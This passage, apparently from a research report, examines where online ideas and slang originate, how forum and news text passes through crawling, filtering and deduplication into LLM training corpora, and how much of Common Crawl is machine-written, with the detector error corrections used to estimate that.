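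These figures are weaker evidence about origins than they seem, because the lag is between peaks of attention, not first appearances. If one blogger posts a phrase on Monday, newspapers pick it up on Tuesday morning and thousands of bloggers repeat it that afternoon, the news peaks first even though a blog had the phrase earlier. To find phrases that had moved from blogs to the news, Leskovec looked for those with a certain share of their total mentions on blogs well before the overall peak, so a phrase that started on one obscure blog would probably not have qualified. The project also counted every site outside Google News as a blog, and many of its phrases must have begun off the web, in speeches and interviews.

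Social media can affect which news stories people notice, even when journalists write them. Wang, Zannettou and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Platform Analysis of Political News Discussion and Sharing on Web Communities*, collected 38 million posts from 2016 to 2018 that linked to 1,073 news sites. They grouped articles about the same political events into stories and used Hawkes models to estimate how communities influenced one another. Twitter and Reddit had a consistent influence on other communities. The_Donald made only about 3% of the Reddit posts in the data, but it influenced other communities much more than its size would suggest. It and 4chan's /pol/ were especially influential in spreading stories that supported anti-immigration rhetoric and conspiracy theories. These forums added attention and commentary to articles that already existed.

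That attention may then affect what journalists write. In *Social Media Influence Mainstream Media*, Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer combined about 70% of the French-language tweets from August 2018 to July 2019 with the online output of 200 news outlets to test whether a story's popularity on Twitter affects editors' decisions. They concluded that it does. If so, automated accounts could change which subjects journalists choose, and thus the human-written part of a corpus, even if the corpus contains none of the accounts' own posts.

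### Who starts new words

New words are easier to detect than new ideas, because a researcher can count how often people use a particular string of letters in each place and week. Eisenstein, O'Connor and colleagues (2012), in *Diffusion of Lexical Change in Social Media*, did this for thousands of words in 107 million tweets by 2.7 million accounts in the United States. They wanted to know which cities influence which others, and used a vector autoregressive model, which predicts each place's activity from earlier activity everywhere. In simplified form,

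activity(w, r, t) = Σₛ a(s→r) · activity(w, s, t − 1) + random variation,

where w is a word, r is a city, t is a period of time and the sum runs over all cities s. The coefficient a(s→r) measures how strongly use in city s predicts later use in city r. It is the same for all words, so one word that happens to appear in Atlanta before Washington has little effect on it. If thousands of words tend to follow that route, the coefficient from Atlanta to Washington will be clearly positive.

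Large populations and short distances made influence between cities more likely, but demographic similarity mattered more, especially in race. Slang from a city with a large Black population was more likely to reach a distant city with a similar population than the distance alone would suggest. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that online language was reproducing the divisions of spoken American English instead of merging into a single "netspeak" dialect. Their data are for whole cities and don't identify who coined the words. The method also shares a weakness with the Hawkes models. If two cities pick up a word from the same song at different speeds, one will appear to have influenced the other.

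Researchers also have to decide which words are new. The word list in *Networks and Identity Drive Geographic Properties of the Diffusion of Linguistic Innovation* (2022) began with 1.17 million entries from Urban Dictionary, a slang catalogue that anyone can add to. The researchers removed rare words, words that were already popular before 2013, and names, because people have to use a product's name to talk about it. They counted variants, such as a new verb and its past tense, as one word. They attribute how the remaining words spread geographically to both social networks and identity.

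People may say a word long before it first appears in writing. *The Social Dynamics of Language Change in Online Networks* (2016) follows words typical of eight American cities and traces several of them, including "hella" and "cookout", back to speech. Twitter is a place where observers first see such words in large numbers, but its users were already saying them.

These studies show that shared identity, especially racial identity, helps determine where a word spreads next, but they don't establish whether well-connected or poorly connected users coin more of the words that last. They also suggest that a website can be the wrong unit for finding where new words start, because a word may come from a group of people scattered across a very large platform, whose posts are a small fraction of its text. Machine-written posts could far outnumber that group's posts in a general sample while barely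 changing the total amount of text on the platform.

### Text that is ahead of its time

A new idea often comes without a new word, and later versions of it may not share a sentence with the original. Vicinanza, Goldberg and Srivastava (2023), in *A deep-learning model of prescient ideas*, therefore looked for what they called prescient language, which was surprising when someone used it and became ordinary later.

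They measured surprise with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. A researcher hides each word of a sentence in turn and records the probability that the model gives to the real word. The result for the whole sentence is its perplexity,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | the other words) ),

where n is the number of words and wᵢ is the hidden one. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Zhang and Evans (2025) use a language model's perplexity in a similar way to measure surprise in science, reasoning that such models have learned to expect the ideas in their training text.

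The prescience measure compares a sentence's perplexity, or how surprising it is, under two models, one trained on text from the speaker's own period and one trained on later text. Suppose the manager of a small firm said in 2006 that companies would soon rent computing power by the hour. If the sentence has a perplexity of 50 under the 2006 model and 20 under the later one, it scores as prescient. A routine welcome to shareholders has a low perplexity under both models, so it doesn't score well. Neither does gibberish, which would score well on surprise alone but has a high perplexity under both models.

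The study described in *To Discover Breakthrough Ideas, Look to the Outsiders* (Simmons, 2024) covered 5 million speeches in the US Congress from 1961 onwards, 4.2 million court decisions over 50 years, and transcripts of 108,000 quarterly calls in which companies discussed their results with investors. In all three fields, prescient language was more likely to come from the periphery than from the core. State appeals courts were 22 times more likely than the Supreme Court to produce a highly prescient decision, and the smallest companies were eight times more likely than the largest to produce prescient language.

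The differences are large, but the people at this "periphery" are hardly obscure. A state appeals judge is a senior official, and even the smallest company in the data was large enough to hold calls with investors. Because the study compares more and less prominent members of established institutions, it provides little evidence about anonymous forums, whose members may lack both the expertise and the audience of a judge.

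The periphery's advantage may also come partly from how courts divide their work. The Supreme Court mostly chooses which cases to hear, and often takes up a question after lower courts have disagreed about it, so its language would look late even if its justices were highly inventive. *Judicial Hierarchy and Discursive Influence* distinguishes between two ways the Court could change legal language, by selecting cases and by writing something new itself. A court that mainly selects cases can greatly influence later text without originating much of it. Goldberg interprets his own result similarly, saying that the justices codify changes that have already emerged in lower courts.

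A company could score high because of its industry. Small firms are common in young industries, and if an industry grows, its vocabulary becomes widely familiar. An unoriginal manager at an early solar company may therefore score higher than an inventive one at a railway. A high score shows that a speaker used language that later became common, but not that anyone learned it from them.

It also doesn't show that the idea was good. The model identified the segregationist senator John Stennis, who opposed every civil rights bill of the 1960s but defended that position on grounds of limited government and individual freedom. His argument that policy should ignore race anticipated later campaigns against affirmative action. The model also identified Newt Gingrich, a future Speaker of the House, for a partisan style, unusual in the late 1980s, that has since become common.

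### Testing the measure on other texts

In *Locating the Leading Edge of Cultural Change*, Griebel, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested the method on about 40,000 articles in literary studies, 43,000 in economics, and 8,900 works of English-language fiction. Nobody has a list of which texts were innovative, so they compared the scores with two imperfect signs. Innovative work tends to attract citations, and young authors tend to introduce new ideas and expressions. Young authors in the literary data received fewer citations than older ones, so a measure that agreed with both signs would be more convincing than one that only tracked fame.

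The original prescience score fitted these signs rather poorly. A version that also used a model of earlier text explained more than twice as much of the variation. They call it precocity:

precocity = 2 · (perplexity in the past − perplexity in the future) / (perplexity in the past + perplexity in the future).

A passage with a perplexity of 60 in the earlier model and 40 in the later one scores 2 × 20/100 = 0.4. A passage with the same perplexity in both models scores zero.

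Texts that were ahead of their time tended to have more citations and younger authors. The best methods explained 7% to 10% of the variation in citations and up to about 8% of the variation in authors' ages. Those are modest amounts, but even a perfect measure of innovation would not explain all of the variation in citations, because citations also depend on factors such as a university's prestige.

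In every test, scoring a text by the most forward-looking quarter of its passages gave better results than scoring it by all of them. An influential article may contain one new idea surrounded by conventional prose. The average post on a forum could therefore be a poor guide to what the forum contributes.

Griebel and colleagues' findings complicate the claim that ideas come from the periphery. Young authors, who are in a kind of peripheral position, were ahead, but so were highly cited ones. This shows that prominence and being early can go together. It doesn't prove that famous people have more new ideas, because the citations came after publication and may be a reward for being early. Different ways of representing a text sometimes gave different results about whether it was ahead. A writer can, for example, be ahead in subject matter but behind in style. The study also found that an older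 method based on groups of related words often did as well as neural networks.

Unusual ideas might survive better at the edge of a network, plausibly because people with few connections meet less opposition while an idea is still weak. People at the centre constantly hear from others who hold the dominant view. *Transformation starts at the periphery of networks where pushback is less* develops this argument and gives the example of a controversial innovation at the chemical company BASF. It came from the firm's Argentinian branch, where poor communication with the rest of the company gave people time to develop it. The paper acknowledges that real cases are much messier than theoretical models, and most of its evidence on innovation in organisations is qualitative. Case studies of successful outsiders also leave out the many isolated ideas that failed.

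### Much new content, few lasting ideas

The studies of news and memes find that a few large sources start most of what others copy, while the study of prescience finds more lasting ideas at the periphery. These findings differ partly because the first concerns totals and the second concerns rates. Suppose a large site publishes 10,000 posts a month, and 20 of them contain an idea that people still use a decade later. A hundred small sites together publish 1,000 posts in the same month, and 8 of them contain such an idea. A post from the small sites is four times as likely to contain a lasting idea, but the large site supplies 20 of the 28.

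If the eightfold difference among companies also held for websites, the core would have to publish more than eight times as much as the periphery to supply most of the lasting ideas. Large platforms may well publish that much, but nobody knows whether the ratio found in investor calls also applies to forums.

The studies also cover very different lengths of time. An outlet can copy a news story in seconds, and half the memes that spread did so within about nine hours. The perplexity models that Griebel and colleagues trained span 36 years. Most of what people copy in an afternoon will have no effect on how they write a generation later, and an idea that does may have spread too slowly for anyone to detect its spread in a month-long crawl. A peripheral idea may reach most readers through the core, as when the Supreme Court adopts the reasoning of a state court. Most text mentioning the idea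 would then come from central sources, and a language model would learn it mainly from them.

Of the measures researchers have used, precocity comes closest to measuring conceptual novelty, especially when they apply it to a text's most forward-looking passages. Copy detection misses an idea once someone rephrases it, and word counts miss ideas expressed in ordinary vocabulary, but precocity can detect familiar words in an unfamiliar combination. It compares a text with earlier writing to filter out language that was already common, and with later writing to filter out nonsense. Because it still measures language, a fashion or a growing industry can score as highly as a new idea, and a good idea that everyone ignored scores low.

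Machine-written text may make precocity less reliable. If language models write much of the web in 2035, the phrases they overuse will be unsurprising to a model trained on that year's text. A machine-written forum post from 2023 that contains those phrases could then look ahead of its time, even though it contained nothing new. To find out where ideas start today, researchers will need to know which later texts people wrote.

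## How community text enters a training corpus

Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram were among the most central sites in Morina and Bernstein's study of memes. None of the four is among the 500 websites with the most pages in Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. Language models can still learn from what people first post on these sites, because other sites repeat it and some developers pay for direct access. How much of this text reaches a training corpus depends on crawling, filtering and deduplication.

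### Which pages the crawler visits

Each month, Common Crawl's crawler starts from a list of known sites, follows links and fetches a sample of pages rather than copying whole websites. Volunteers can add sites to the list, and Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes one such addition. Common Crawl reports that its July 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages, fewer than the 3 to 5 billion a month that Stoltz and colleagues give.

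Baack (2024) interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. Since 2017 the organisation has prioritised sites almost entirely by harmonic centrality, the measure of incoming links that Morina and Bernstein used. A site with a high score is more likely to enter a crawl, and the crawler fetches more of its pages. The crawler also gives extra priority to pages it has never fetched or has not visited for a while. The cut-off score depends on the monthly quota. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk.

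A small specialist forum with few incoming links will appear in crawls irregularly. If it has a 20% chance of entering each monthly crawl, it has a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of appearing at least once in a year, though perhaps with only a handful of threads. This calculation treats the months as independent, which overstates the chance for some sites. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano (2026) studied Common Crawl's archives from 2020 to 2025 and found that the overlap between crawls could not be explained if every site had the same chance of selection. A model with a persistent core of sites and a changing outer shell fitted better, and even the sites in the shell seemed to have unequal chances.

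Imageboards such as 4chan delete old threads to make room for new ones, often within days, so most threads disappear between one monthly crawl and the next. News articles usually stay online for years, which gives the crawler many chances to find them.

In Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, Wikipedia had 4.3 million pages and Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, had 1.4 million. The Spanish newspaper El País had about 181,000 and CBS News about 151,000. Stack Exchange, Quora, 4chan and the New York Times are missing from the top 500 sites by page count. A missing site could still have up to about 77,900 pages, the count for the last site on the list. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented because the crawler follows their access rules and tries not to overload their servers.

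A single month's count also understates how much of a site the whole archive holds. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change. A forum thread that nobody replies to any more may be in a 2019 crawl but in no recent ones. A developer who uses only recent crawls would miss some of these threads, many of which date from before ChatGPT.

### Logins, robots.txt and licences

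The crawler cannot read pages behind a login, and it skips pages that a site disallows in robots.txt, a short public file of instructions for crawlers. The file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow it, as Common Crawl does. Facebook has blocked Common Crawl for many years, and Baack names the New York Times among the publishers that began blocking it because they did not want AI companies to train on their work. The newspaper had been one of the most common sources in RefinedWeb, a corpus described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023).

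According to Willison's *Google is the only search engine that works on Reddit now* (2024), Reddit changed its robots.txt file around 25 June 2024 to forbid all crawlers from fetching anything. Google's crawler appeared to receive a different file. New Reddit posts stopped appearing in Bing and DuckDuckGo, while Google had a licence reportedly worth $60 million a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reddit blocks Bing, several other search engines from indexing its platform* (2024). The ban affects only new visits, so any Reddit pages that Common Crawl had already fetched remain in its older archives, which developers can still use.

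Common Crawl cites a 2025 study that found almost no loss of general knowledge in models trained without sites that forbid crawling. This is plausible because most facts appear on many websites. The study is much weaker evidence about the loss of ordinary conversation, which other sites have little reason to reprint.

Reddit has also licensed its posts to OpenAI. Both agreements were still running when Reddit reported its results for the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle News' *Reddit tops Q3 forecasts, lifts outlook as AI ads power growth*. The company had also sued Perplexity AI and three other firms over alleged scraping. By July 2026 Reddit was debating whether to renew the Google agreement, because AI answers in Google's search results were taking away Reddit's visitors, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026). About a week later,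 with the dispute with Google still unresolved, Reddit published its next results without announcing any new data licences. Its shares fell 21%, their largest ever drop, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* reports that advertising brought in $762 million of the quarter's $805 million in revenue, so licences and everything else came to about 5%. A licensing agreement shows that a developer can obtain the posts, but not how many of them go into pretraining, and a company might want them mainly for search results.

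News publishers have made similar agreements, some after going to court. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list, includes a commercial deal that settled the Brazilian newspaper Folha's lawsuit against OpenAI. A forum with a few thousand members is much less likely to get such an offer, so its text reaches developers through a crawl or copies, if at all. The same is probably true of 4chan, whose text most developers would rather filter out than buy.

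### Filters for language, offensive words and quality

Raw crawls contain menus, error messages, advertisements and pornography, so developers filter them before training. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how Google built C4, an influential corpus, from the April 2019 crawl, keeping only pages that a language detector classed as English with at least 99% probability. Pages from a forum whose members switch between English and Tagalog would often fail that test.

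C4's filters also removed every page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms. This rule is much more likely to remove a discussion than an article, because one reply can eliminate a whole thread. If a fraction q of replies contain a listed word, and replies are independent, a page with n replies survives with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. On a polite hobby forum where one reply in 100 contains such a word, a page with 10 replies has a 90% chance of survival and a page with 100 replies has a 37% chance. On an imageboard where the rate is one in ten, about one in 38,000 pages with 100 replies would survive. A news article has one author and usually an editor, so it is fairly unlikely to be removed.

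The list was mainly a tool against pornography, and Baack notes that it also removed harmless pages from LGBTQ communities. Another common rule keeps only lines that end with a punctuation mark, which favours edited prose over casual posts. (What a model loses when developers remove toxic text is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

Many developers now also use quality filters, small models that score each document, and keep the documents with the highest scores. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how two of these filters affect different kinds of page. They began with 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl that had already been through basic cleaning and deduplication. A large language model labelled a sample of the pages by topic and format, with 24 categories of each, and smaller models trained on those labels classified the rest. The researchers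 call the system WebOrganizer.

One of the filters, FineWeb-Edu, predicts how educational a language model would rate a page. The other, DCLM-fasttext, scores text by how closely it resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. With each filter, Wettig and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens, or about 15% of the corpus. The table gives each format's share of the tokens before and after filtering.

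| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Comment sections and discussion forums share a category because the labelling model could not reliably tell them apart, so the 8.3% includes comments under news articles and blog posts. Adding question-and-answer sites brings the total for all discussion formats to about 9%, which is an upper limit for forums in the ordinary sense.

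Each filter kept only 15% of the tokens, so a format could gain share and still lose most of its text. About 8% of the discussion text passed FineWeb-Edu, and about 22% passed DCLM-fasttext. For encyclopedia-style articles, the figures were 63% and 29%. Developers who start from the same crawl can therefore end up with almost three times as much discussion text, depending on which filter they choose.

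A forum's subject also affects how much of its text survives filtering. Pages about family, friends and relationships made up 4.8% of the corpus before filtering but 1.3% after the FineWeb-Edu filter, while science and technology grew from 4.1% to 15.8%. Such a filter may favor a small forum where engineers answer one another's questions, but probably not a support group for divorced parents. DCLM-fasttext left the share of pages on relationships almost unchanged, at 4.4%.

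Developers choose these filters because models trained on the results score better on tests. In experiments by Wettig and colleagues, average accuracy on nine tests rose from 51.6% without a quality filter to 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1% with DCLM-fasttext. But on Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations, FineWeb-Edu lowered the score from 49.9% to 47.9%. A drop would be expected if the filter removes conversation about ordinary life, but the models had only about 1.4 billion parameters, and a two-point difference may be chance.

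DCLM-fasttext could also score machine-written posts higher than human ones, because it gives higher scores to text that resembles GPT-4's conversations. Wettig and colleagues did not test this. If so, a forum's machine-written replies would be more likely to reach the corpus than the human replies around them.

*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides data on what happens to particular websites, which WebOrganizer's categories do not show. The data include page counts by website for 96 Common Crawl snapshots and the page addresses in three finished corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX. If a snapshot contains 50,000 pages from a forum and the corpus made from it contains 2,000, then 4% of the forum's pages survived. C4 allows the cleanest comparison because it comes from one snapshot. The survival rate alone does not show whether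 filtering or deduplication removed the missing pages.

### What deduplication removes

To find repeated text, developers commonly compare documents by their overlapping runs of words, for example every run of five. The similarity of documents A and B is

J(A, B) = (number of runs in both) / (number of runs in at least one).

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long. MinHash replaces each document with a short list of numbers, and two documents have the same number at any position in the list with probability J, their Jaccard similarity. A program might divide 100 of these numbers into 20 groups of five and flag a pair of documents as duplicates if any whole group matches, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰. This probability is above 99.9% for a similarity of 0.8 and about 0.6% for a similarity of 0.2.

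Deduplication works very well on copied spam. If someone posts the same 200-word advertisement on 10,000 pages that contain little else, the crawl collects two million words and deduplication removes all but about 200.

A spammer with a language model can instead write 10,000 versions. If each version changes every fifth word, it still shares 80% of its words with the original, but every run of five words contains a changed word, so the similarity is zero. The program keeps all two million words. A quality filter may still remove them, but the table above shows that some spam passes those filters.

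Comparing embeddings would catch more of the reworded versions, since their meanings are nearly the same. But a threshold loose enough to remove every version of the advertisement might also remove hundreds of replies in which gardeners independently recommend the same treatment for slugs.

Some methods remove repeated passages instead of whole documents. RefinedWeb's developers did this, which often shortened the pages that remained. On forums, where people quote the post they are answering, such a method could delete the quotation and leave the reply. On imageboards, it would remove the passages that users paste into many threads.

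Deduplication removes the most copies from news sites, because many of them print the same agency dispatches. Which copy stays is often arbitrary. Wettig and colleagues removed repeated text with a Bloom filter, a compact record of the text that a program has already processed. This method keeps whichever copy is processed first, even if it was published later, so a reprint can displace the original. The K2-Horizon developers avoided some of this by ranking their sources, but such a ranking doesn't show who wrote the text first.

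### A phrase from a closed forum

An invented example shows how these steps combine. Members of an aquarium forum that requires a login start calling a tank with running pumps and no fish a "ghost tank", and use the phrase in 40 threads. One member repeats it on Reddit, where it appears in five more threads. A newspaper then quotes it in a feature on the hobby, and 11 sister papers reprint the article. Finally, a volunteer explains the phrase on a public wiki.

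| Where the phrase appears | Pages | What happens to them | Pages in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium forum | 40 | The login keeps the crawler out | 0 |
| Reddit | 5 | Reddit's robots.txt forbids crawling | 0 |
| Newspaper and reprints | 12 | The newspaper blocks the crawler but its sister papers don't, and deduplication keeps one reprint | 1 |
| Wiki | 1 | The crawler fetches it, and it passes the filters | 1 |

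Two of the 58 pages survive, and neither comes from the communities that invented and spread the phrase. A filter like FineWeb-Edu would be more likely to keep the wiki page than the newspaper article. A developer with a Reddit licence could add the five Reddit threads, but would still have nothing from the forum.

A model trained on this corpus can learn what a ghost tank is, but not how the members teased one another about it or consoled someone whose fish had died. Journalists and wiki editors can preserve an idea much better than a conversation when they retell it. Closed forums may therefore influence what models know more than how models expect people to treat one another.

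Machine-written text could take the same route. If a program had posted the phrase on the aquarium forum, the journalist and the wiki editor might have repeated it without knowing. An accurate machine-text detector would not reject their pages, because people wrote them.

Communities can also shape a corpus without anyone copying their words. Baack explains that the research group EleutherAI built Pile-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl, by training a classifier to find pages similar to a set of examples of good writing. The examples were web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. A blog that nobody on Reddit had mentioned could therefore be included if it resembled the upvoted pages. Baack objects that these voters are a fairly uniform group and include members of toxic communities. The DCLM-fasttext filter also depends partly on Reddit, since its reference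 collection includes answers from the subreddit Explain Like I'm Five. If developers build future filters from recent votes, automated accounts could influence what enters a corpus by voting.

### What leading developers do not disclose

Nearly all of this evidence comes from corpora whose makers published their methods. Common Crawl was once a good guide to what leading models were trained on, too. It supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, and a 2024 Mozilla report found that 64% of 47 language models used at least one filtered version of it, according to Common Crawl. But OpenAI released no information about GPT-4's pretraining data, and Meta released none for Llama 2. Baack reports that companies justify withholding this information by citing competition. Some models have public training data and code, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo and the Swiss government-backed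 Apertus, but Stoltz and colleagues describe them as much rarer than the alternatives.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, which may cover a different set of sites from Common Crawl. Outsiders generally do not know which forums these crawlers visit, how much licensed text goes into pretraining, or what the filters remove. Wettig and colleagues mention an indirect method that estimates the makeup of a private corpus from the model's tokenisation rules, which reflect the character strings that were common in the text. Such estimates may reveal the rough proportions of different languages or of computer code, but they are far too coarse to show whether the corpus includes a particular forum.

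## How much of the crawled web is machine-written, and where

Common Crawl's snapshots are public, so researchers can measure how much machine-written text they contain. Estimates published in 2026 range from a tenth of English-language pages to half of new articles. Most of this spread comes from differences in what each team counted, but some is still unexplained.

### Five million pages from 71 crawls

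Visokay and colleagues made the most thorough measurement, using all 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. For each snapshot, they sorted the domains (registered site names, such as wikipedia.org) into six tiers by PageRank, which gives a site a high score if many important sites link to it. They then drew up to 20,000 domains, including every domain in the top tier, and took a random set of pages from each. They used tiers because a simple random draw of pages would have included few from the most heavily linked sites. The final sample has 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains.

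A page was eligible if it had at least 500 characters (about 80 English words) of main text after a program stripped out menus and similar material. About 58% of captured pages qualified. The researchers counted a page as machine-written if a language model had generated or edited its text, so the count includes essays that people wrote and then polished with a chatbot.

By this definition, the share was 23.6% in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At these rates, the share would have been about 2% in early 2023 and 11% at the start of 2025. A developer who pools many years of crawls therefore gets a much smaller share of machine-written text than one who uses only the latest crawl.

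### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector is a program that labels text as human or machine-written, and it makes mistakes in both directions. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of machine text that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of human text that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, the detector will flag a share

q = p · Se + (1 − p) · (1 − Sp),

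where the first term covers the machine-written pages it catches and the second covers false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1),

which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction.

The study's main detector, Open Pangram, caught 72% of the machine-written English text in a standard benchmark and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. Suppose it flags 2,000 out of 10,000 English-only pages today. The estimated share of machine-written pages is then (0.20 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.155 / 0.675, or about 23%. The detector would have caught about 1,650 of the 2,300 machine-written pages and wrongly flagged about 350 human-written ones.

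In this example the two kinds of error partly cancel out, but when machine text is rare, false alarms can badly distort the result. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, calculate that if 5% of websites are mostly machine-written, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate is wrong about one in six of the sites it flags, even if it catches every machine-written site.

Error rates also vary widely by type of page. On pages that combine English with another language, Open Pangram's false-alarm rate was 28.5%, so an uncorrected count for 2019 would have classed more than a quarter of them as machine-written. In non-English text, it detected only 36% of the machine-written text.

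Visokay and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates and the machine-written share together, using a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the ranges with data. The false-alarm rates come from the 30 crawls before January 2022, when almost every flag must have been a mistake, and they can differ by language, page length, tier and domain ending. As a check, the researchers ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of these early pages, and it flagged two. The sensitivities come from text of known authorship. A second detector, Binoculars, also scores the English pages. The researchers then reweight the results to match the real mixture of pages in each crawl. The range for August 2026, 22.9% to 24.4%, includes the uncertainty about the error rates.

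That range is still too narrow, because it assumes that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. In 14 other versions of the model that kept this assumption, the estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no change in the error rates gave 27.7%, but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate drift from crawl to crawl, the final estimate was between 9% and 22%, depending on how freely the rate could drift. Flags can rise because there is more machine text or because a detector has become worse at recognising human text, and researchers can't tell which without labelled pages from 2026.

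The true share could also be higher than 24%. The model's fitted values imply that Open Pangram catches more than 90% of machine-written English pages, but it caught only 72% in the benchmark. If the benchmark is closer to the truth, the model misses many machine-written pages. Binoculars performed barely better than chance on these web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

### Small commercial sites have the most

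The table shows the model's estimates for different groups of eligible pages in August 2026.

| Group of pages | Share containing machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|
| Most central tier | 11.6% |
| Least central tier | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
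| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The machine-written share rises at every step from the most central tier of domains to the least central. The most central tier is one domain in every 100,000, or about 900 in all. The least central is the bottom 90%, which includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. Differences in language, length and domain ending explain almost none of the rise. Giving every tier the same mixture of these changes the shares only slightly, to 11.1% in the most central tier and 26.7% in the least central.

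The two least central tiers account for 78.8% of the increase since December 2021. They hold 70.5% of the pages, so they would have supplied most of the increase even if the machine-written share had risen equally in every tier. But it rose by 24 percentage points in those two tiers, compared with 16 in the other four. Uncorrected figures would have hidden some of the difference, because before 2022 Open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9% of English-only pages in the top tier and 2.7% in the lowest.

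Someone who followed links at random would see a smaller share of machine-written text than the overall figure. Over the whole period, the top tier held about 4% of eligible pages, but they would have spent about 30% of their time there.

The high figure for .com suggests that much of the machine-written text is commercial, and He and Govindan found the same with a different method. They classified whole websites by scoring 15 pages from each, so that errors on single pages would tend to cancel out. The mostly machine-written sites sold goods and services more often than other sites did, fewer were personal, and many had the same owner. They also did less to keep readers, such as offering subscriptions, and seemed to earn their money from one-off visits.

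The estimate for non-English pages is the least certain in the table. Researchers could test Open Pangram's sensitivity only on text from language models of around 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the tests covered. The estimated share ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% across versions of the estimation model, but the share for English-only pages is much higher in every version. The comparison by length is also doubtful. It relies on the assumption that detectors catch machine text equally well at every length, but they generally do worse on short passages, so some of the gap between long and short pages may be an artefact.

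### Why other studies find 10%, 35% or 50%

In August 2026, Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reported that 10% of English-language pages in a July crawl showed significant signs of AI authorship. This is hard to reconcile with Visokay and colleagues' results, because both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues' comparable figure, for English pages only, is 32.8%, so the gap is larger than it looks.

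Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the text each team scored. Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls and used Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page, which includes menus and footers. Visokay and colleagues removed that material, then dropped pages with too little text left. They calculate that without these steps the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English-language pages. They write that this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range.

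Pew probably also set a stricter cut-off, since its version of the test flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the other study. A stricter cut-off misses more machine text, and Pew did not correct for what its detector missed. These differences could account for the rest of the gap, but nobody has tested this by scoring the same pages both ways.

Pew's study makes it less likely that false alarms explain the growth. The researchers ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector that had flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, and it too showed a steady rise.

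Some of the higher estimates describe only new pages, while a crawl also collects pages written before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and they are not a random sample. An earlier poster from the *DeGenTWeb* group, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), shows the same effect for whole websites. About 4% of all its sampled sites were mostly machine-written, compared with 7% of those crawled only after ChatGPT's launch and 10% of those first crawled in 2024 or 2025.

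*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that about 35% of newly published websites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text by mid-2025. The study took monthly samples of pages from August 2022 to May 2025, using the oldest copy of each page in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. It scored the longest paragraph on each English page if that paragraph had at least 100 words. It included only one page from each site, so small sites counted as much as large ones. If small sites contain more machine text, as the crawl data suggest, this choice raises the percentage.

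The highest estimate is from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl with publication dates from January 2020 to March 2026. The share that was mostly machine-written reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two, and it has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. The sample includes only pages with code that identifies them as articles, mainly for search engines, so it probably leans towards sites that publish to attract search traffic, which have a reason to produce articles cheaply.

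| Study | What it counts | When text counts as machine-written | Treatment of detector error | Latest share |
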